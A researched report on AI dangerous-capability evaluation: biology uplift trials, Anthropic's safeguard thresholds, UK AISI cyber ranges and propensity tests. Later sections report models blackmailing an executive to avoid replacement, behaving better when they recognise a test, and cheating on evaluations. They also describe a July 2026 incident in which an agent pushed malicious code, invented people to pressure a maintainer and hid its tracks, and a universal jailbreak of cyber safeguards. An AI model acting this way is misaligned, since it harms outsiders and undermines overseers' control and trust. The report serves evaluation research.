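Anthropic got a different result with Claude Opus 4. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25% ± 13 points and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13 points. Anthropic calls the ratio of these scores the uplift, which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

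Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Ho and Berg point out that five times the control group's average of 25% would be 125%, which makes little sense if the scale stops at 100%. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because Anthropic published neither the scale nor the grading rubric, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The groups were also too small to distinguish the measured uplift of 2.53 from the 2.8 threshold. If the control group's true average had been 22%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9.

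Unlike a question set, a planning trial tests whether a person can use a model, but it leaves out getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and persisting after failures. Planning trials are quick enough to run between training and release, though each one needs participants and specialist graders. Few developers were running even these trials in mid-2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven companies, with one. That indicator apparently left out older work, since OpenAI had run its trial the year before.

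Anthropic's more recent trials use more skilled people. For its trials of Claude Mythos Preview, the company recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. Their protocols for a virology task averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, participants planned for a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, a companion to the summary of the system card.

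### Beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory trials before 2025 were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble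 the work of producing a virus. Staff gave them goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, but no instruction beyond safety training. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

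The interval is wide because almost everybody failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a similar calculation, a trial would need about 900 beginners to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

The results for individual steps were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four tasks after the introductory one, more people succeeded with models than without. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on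 a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably helped a little, and the pooled analysis makes a very large effect on a single task unlikely.

Even this trial left out many of the steps needed to make a weapon. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did not combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do more, but might also have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

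The trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench. The METR researcher who helped run it considers skilled staff the scarcer resource, since the project took four people more than a year. Developers released four frontier models while the participants were working. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. This would suit models that a company can restrict later, but not models that anyone can download, because the company cannot take those back if a trial shows they are dangerous.

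### Why models beat experts while beginners fail

Part of the explanation is that the expert who wrote the test questions has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, picked out the details that matter and described them in the correct terms. A beginner has to do all of this alone and then judge whether the answer is any good. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

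Another part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing materials, a step done entirely on a computer. Active Site had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%, so poor laboratory skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed. They add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written requests.

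Whether the laboratory result is reassuring depends partly on how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. Sceptics of the danger trust laboratory trials more than question sets because the trials test this know-how. They also stress that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg agree that the usual tests barely cover either obstacle, though they suspect that people overstate the importance of manual skill.

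Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make the opposing case in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that tacit knowledge covers very different skills, from handling equipment, which takes weeks to learn, to diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which takes years, and that the simplest kind of misuse needs only basic ones. Active Site's results partly support them, since more than half of the people without models managed the cell culture task, which specialists had expected to be difficult. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three central tasks, so the whole path may require more than basic skills. Jia and colleagues, like some of the researchers behind the reanalysis, write for SecureBio, which makes the VCT. Their arguments should be judged on their merits, but they are not neutral on whether such question sets matter.

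The laboratory trial is the better evidence of what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025. The question sets may be more useful for predicting what beginners could do with later models, because some of the mistakes that held them back were the kind that disappear as scores rise. Neither provides much evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who need less help. A trial with teams of experts would also be harder to design and to run responsibly.

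An attack also requires much more than success in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and people with strong prediction records had expected the trial to show larger effects than Active Site found. They also predicted that if a future trial found that models made success five times as likely, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

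### The "cannot rule out" standard

In May 2025, a month before Active Site's participants started work, Anthropic had to decide which protections Opus 4 needed. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, linked capability thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The stricter level, ASL-3, applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic measured this help against what people could have done with the tools available in 2023.

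Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" tests, in which a poor score shows that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, in which a strong score shows that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor and the 27 that Anthropic had set as the level of concern. It scored 83% on one long virology task and 72% on another, where a score over 80% counted towards ruling the danger in and a score under 50% towards ruling it out. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but found that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Its uplift of 2.53 in the planning trial was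 below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but close enough to be concerning.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It explained in its announcement that the policy required stricter protections when a model reached a threshold or when the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

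Anthropic's standard shifts the burden of proof. If a company adds safeguards only after its tests have shown a danger, a vague or poorly designed test favours release, and the company has little reason to improve it. Under Anthropic's standard, a vague test leads to more safeguards, and the company needs good evidence of safety to avoid them. For example, Opus 4's planning result was far below the uplift of 5 that would have demonstrated significant added risk, so a company that required proof of danger could have kept the older protections.

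Ho and Berg don't think the tests provided strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they consider the precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule this out.

The tests were only part of the reason. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next, most advanced model in this way even if it had not yet established a need, because it wanted to be ready early and to practise. The protections included security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw them if further testing placed Opus 4 below the threshold.

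The standard also depends on what evidence a company accepts as ruling out a danger. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks, in the range for which Anthropic prescribed further evaluation, yet the company concluded from its other results that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic also said it was confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next level, ASL-4, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. Its evidence included two days of questioning by one expert and a set of creative biology questions with no clear passing score, which it called a weak signal. The confidence may have been justified, but a developer that decides for itself when evidence is sufficient keeps much of the freedom that the standard appears to remove.

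Anthropic applied the standard only to the risks it had declared. For those risks, a precaution can be hard to reverse, because even a trial as large as Active Site's could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Precaution also hinders legitimate users, because classifiers sometimes block ordinary biology requests. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce such errors, but kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

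### Anthropic's policy since 2025

By the time it released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic had moved from version 2.0 of its policy to version 3.0. It now judges models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and use a new weapon.

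Anthropic now routinely presumes that its new models have CB-1 capabilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company wrote that it would "treat" the model as having them. It did not treat the model as having reached CB-2, but gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic also restricts access to some versions of a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

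The difficult judgement is now about CB-2. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found the verdict much less clear than for earlier models, and accepted that the model without safeguards could help well-resourced actors. In September, it concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic changed the threshold between the two verdicts, as its August *Risk Report* (2026) records, so they are not quite comparable.

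Anthropic's case that its models fall short of CB-2 is based mainly on their weaknesses. Mythos Preview, for example, tended to favour complicated plans over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, found that the verdict depended mostly on people questioning the model and judging its advice. Such testing can reveal poor judgement that a question set would miss, but it requires scarce experts for each new model.

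## Cyberattacks: from isolated tasks to simulated company networks

Evaluators can stage much more of a cyberattack than of a biological attack. They can build the victim's network, let a model attack it and have a computer check whether the model got in, with no volunteers or expert graders. They can therefore measure a severe scenario that they once had to imagine. Until April 2026, no model had taken over a whole simulated company network in the UK's tests. By November, two models were succeeding on every attempt at a much harder network.

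### Puzzles, chains and networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag puzzles, which it sorts into four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

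Each puzzle tests one skill. A real intruder also has to find out what is on a network, move from one machine to the next, keep track of what it has learned and recover when something fails. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from its first connection to a final goal. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

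A model's skill at individual steps is a poor guide to whether it can complete a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 3% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will complete 19%, and at 99% it will complete 72%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step, but they show how a small improvement in separate skills can turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does.

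Something like this seems to have happened between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports average success rates on isolated network-attack tasks of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra. On AISI's hardest range, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. The two organisations used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who had seen only the isolated tasks would have had little warning of Astra's improvement on the range.

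The Last Ones is still easier than a real network because AISI planted a route for the model to find. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and automated protection on its machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

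Leaving out the planted route makes a success more informative, because the model must find a weakness that the defenders overlooked, as a real intruder would. But failures are harder to interpret, because until a model succeeded, AISI could not be sure that a route existed. A score of zero could have meant that the model was weak or that the network was secure.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real ones. The exercise was more realistic than a test on a simulated company network, though the models were helping the defenders.

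### From April to November 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the control systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking control systems.

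In May, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the model's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The successes on Cooling Tower matter more, because even one shows that a model can complete it.

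AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times in a year, and the second nearly 6 times. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

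AISI published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

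AISI had designed the range to stay difficult for some time. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the first success on The Last Ones. In that time, the best result rose from three successes in ten on a weak network with a planted route to twelve in twelve on a stronger network with no planted route.

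Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were 78%, a model would manage this only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs were on the same network, Zero Energy. More runs on it would not show how the model would do on the network of another company, which may have made fewer mistakes or worse ones.

### What the test conditions allow

An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. They still had no login, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the company. The result is therefore much better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

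Other conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer places to search but also fewer mistakes to find, so it is hard to say whether its size helped or hindered the models.

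AISI also tested the models without their cyber safeguards, and states that the results do not reflect public use. How much this matters depends on how well the safeguards work. The Decoder reported that when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that bypassed them on every malicious cyber request the researchers tried. OpenAI has since improved the safeguards. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long intrusion requires the model to comply many times, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice, but an attacker can also keep trying.

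Safeguards matter less once anyone can download an equally capable model, because users can remove that model's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, people could be running something like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards by mid-2027. On this view, the safeguards-off result is a rough forecast of what less restricted attackers may have later. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

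Like other test scores, these results are only a lower bound on ability. Zorz notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved them.

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That rating can be based on a new kind of attack against "hardened targets", but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings could both be correct, because even a test this realistic does not settle what counts as hardened. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, which is more than some companies do, but it had no defenders and was missing one protection.

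### What a whole network leaves out

No security team was monitoring Zero Energy, so a model could act conspicuously without anyone disconnecting a machine or locking an account. This is a large omission because the median run took more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to respond. Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no difference between the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed on Zero Energy, averaged 51%, and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, averaged 52%. Evasion is the skill that matters most against live defenders, so the gap between the two models might be much smaller on a defended range. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy has only part of this.

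A range also cannot show whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed and scale. Writing as a security practitioner, Sanabria argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that most criminals want easy money and that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles. Old, unrepaired flaws still work well for criminals, so they have little reason to pay for a model to find new ones.

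Recent attacks mostly support him. On 3 November, the NCSC said that software makers were repairing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit correspondingly more of them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. The growing harm therefore does not depend on the ability to do original research, which made the Zero Energy result striking. That ability may matter more for attacks on well-protected targets, which could do much greater damage but few people have reason to attempt.

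Most attackers who use AI direct it themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Zero Energy did not measure how much a model helps attackers like these.

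A single breach also falls far short of mass harm. The extortionist in Jackson and colleagues' example demanded up to $500,000 from each victim. At that size, 200,000 payments would be needed to reach $100 billion, the lower end of what OpenAI counts as severe economic damage. To cause harm on that scale, an attacker would have to breach an enormous number of companies, or one that a great many people depend on. The low cost of a run makes breaching many companies more plausible than it used to be, though the $168 covers only the model, not the work of choosing victims, collecting money and avoiding arrest.

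Cooling Tower comes closest to the second route, because industrial control systems run physical machinery. But a range helps to estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, not the damage that follows. Taking control of a simulated plant does not show how long a real one would be out of action or whether anyone would be hurt, because that depends on backup equipment, manual controls and how quickly the operators react.

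### Do evaluators test hacking because it is easy to score?

A sceptic could argue that evaluators pay so much attention to hacking because it is easy to score. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, while the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. Building a range is expensive, but evaluators can reuse it for each new model and get a result within days. A developer that must report something before a release therefore has a reason to prefer such tests, and OpenAI's measurability criterion also favours them.

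There is some circumstantial evidence for this objection. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks. For example, one scenario in Meta's framework is an automated takeover of a company network protected by the best available practices, but the ability it lists as necessary is solving complex capture-the-flag puzzles at a professional's level. Meta chose a convenient proxy for a severe event. A range like Zero Energy is a much better proxy, so progress in testing has addressed part of the criticism.

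The objection is stronger for harms that depend on deceiving people. Jackson and colleagues chose phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or money, as the case study for their method. A computer can check whether a model controls a server, but not whether an employee would have believed its email. Meta nevertheless has a threshold for large-scale scams, and AISI has developed a way to measure how models assist with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Tests for these harms have to stop before a real victim loses money, whereas an attack on a simulated company network can run to completion.

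Automatic scoring is also less reliable than it looks. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To know what a score means, an evaluator has to read what the agent did, and a run on Zero Energy used about 73 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Checking the runs properly would take up much of the labour that automatic scoring saves.

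The best reply to the objection is that hacking skill also affects other risks. Evaluators rely on isolated computers to contain the models they test, and developers rely on security to stop thieves from taking a model and removing its biology safeguards. A model that can break into a network may be able to defeat both kinds of protection. OpenAI recognised in its 2025 framework that such a model could also undermine the company's tracking of every other risk. Evaluators would therefore have good reason to run cyber tests even if no criminal ever used the model.

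Events in the summer of 2026 gave this reply considerable support. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. The AI Security Institute's own incident occurred in an exercise that compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs. After the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that a company building AI has "to be able to contain it".

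But in most of those cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which did not take the level of skill that Zero Energy measures. Evaluators worried about containment may learn more from testing it directly, for example with the benchmark AISI introduced in March 2026 to see whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. They also need to know whether a model will try. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attacked outsiders without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. Cyber range scores could not have resolved that disagreement, because agents on a range have instructions to attack.

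## Invented situations that test whether a model will misbehave

To test whether a model would do harm without being told to, evaluators invent a situation that gives it a motive and an opportunity, then observe what it does. The harmful act is usually easy, such as sending an email, because the test is meant to measure the model's propensity to do harm rather than its skill.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

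The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which covered 16 models from several developers. Researchers made each model an email agent at an invented company and gave it a harmless business goal. The model learned from the company's messages that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

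Other versions of the test gave models a chance to leak company secrets or, in an extreme case, to take an action that could lead to a death. Models from every major developer in the study did something harmful in at least some runs. In its account of the study, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such conduct in real use at the time.

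The control conditions are more informative than the headline rates. The scenarios included two possible reasons for misconduct: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either alone produced misconduct in at least some models. When the researchers removed both, misconduct almost disappeared, so the models were not simply blackmailing anyone whose secret they came across. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

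The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. This suggests that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which would mean that staged tests understate the danger. But the researchers did not randomly assign what the model said, and whatever led it to call one run real and another a test may also have affected whether it chose blackmail.

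### Thousands of scenes instead of one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 979 scenarios to avoid relying on a single scene. Language models wrote the scenarios, and people then reviewed them. Each scenario gives an agent a job and two tools that could finish it. One tool is safe, while the other is quicker but uses a dangerous ability in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself. The instructions forbid the second tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so a model can choose a dangerous action that it could not carry out by itself.

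Whenever the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message and is told that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. It then receives messages from increasingly senior people, and the pressure rises through as many as twelve levels. The test has 5,874 tasks in all and uses six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, shortages of money and threats to the agent's own survival. A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the levels run out. Scoring is automatic because a program only has to record which tool the agent used.

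Every model misbehaved more under high pressure than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's propensity was only weakly related to its general capability. If this holds for newer models, an evaluator cannot infer one from the other.

The high scores are partly a result of the procedure. If a model has a 12% chance of giving in at each of the twelve levels, it will give in at some point in about 78% of tasks, because its chance of holding out every time is 0.88 to the twelfth power, or about 22%. A real manager would probably have the safe tool repaired long before the twelfth complaint.

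A comparison within the benchmark avoids this problem. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the model was apparently reacting more to the original, alarming names than to the described consequences. Those names may also have made it more obvious that the task was a test.

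### What the critics object to

The most thorough criticism of this research came from inside AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers who had raised the animals wrote down their most impressive signs and paid little attention to the rest. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimp Nim could use language, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange. Terrace proposed that chimps produced signs more or less at random until they got a treat.

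Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They object to anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes human motives to models without good reason. In one experiment they describe, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. Here too, a mundane explanation is possible, which is that the model was following its instructions.

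This criticism applies unevenly. *Agentic Misalignment* had control conditions, and PropensityBench uses thousands of scored tasks instead of anecdotes. Neither feature addresses the complaint that the scenes are contrived. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models few acceptable ways to reach their goals, and researchers studying misconduct have reason to choose scenes that produce it. A hidden affair alongside news of a dismissal also resembles the start of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing may simply continue the plot. The 96% figure is a proportion of repeated runs of one story, and it can't be converted into a daily rate for a real email agent because nobody knows how often such an agent would encounter a similar situation.

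Defenders of such tests can accept all this and still find them useful. A single run in which a model resorts to blackmail refutes the claim that its safety training rules blackmail out, and the developer can then look for the cause before a real case occurs. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods partly because they take the risks seriously, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to infer from the results. But an evaluator can't compare harms just by knowing that they are possible, because nearly any harm is possible in some invented situation.

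### One failure in a million runs

The other defence is that even a very rare failure matters if a model runs often enough. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one run in a million, and each run is independent. A company that runs it a million times a day would see one such event a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any day and 99.9% over a week. An evaluator who runs the model 1,000 times before release has a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

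Ruling out such a rate takes far more runs than detecting a common failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator needs about three million clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, because a model that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures in that many runs. More generally, n clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate with the same confidence. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at the company in the example. If one failure turns up, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same one-in-a-million limit.

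GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. Short email scenes are much cheaper, but repeating one scene three million times would only put an upper bound on the failure rate in that scene. The bound would apply to real use only if the test runs were a random sample of the situations the model will meet there, and invented scenes are not a random sample.

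Staged tests can still supply part of the answer. Suppose a model meets a strong temptation in one run in 10,000 and gives in 1% of the time. It then misbehaves in one run in a million, but an evaluator who stages only the temptations needs about 300 runs in which the model never gives in to show that it does so less than 1% of the time. The evaluator has to use records of real use to estimate how often temptations arise. This makes the problem manageable if the staged temptations resemble the real ones.

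The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's tests and training. It found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 120 million transcripts. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, from cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the same four incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times the first. Neither is a rate for customers' use, and both could be too low if the searches missed incidents.

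### The UK institute's July 2026 test

Something similar happened much more often in July 2026, when AISI compared two cyber ranges in a test that was not designed to tempt models into misbehaving. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

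In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

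AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed, as it had in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident earlier that month. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with faulty instructions. But agents also acted against outsiders in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

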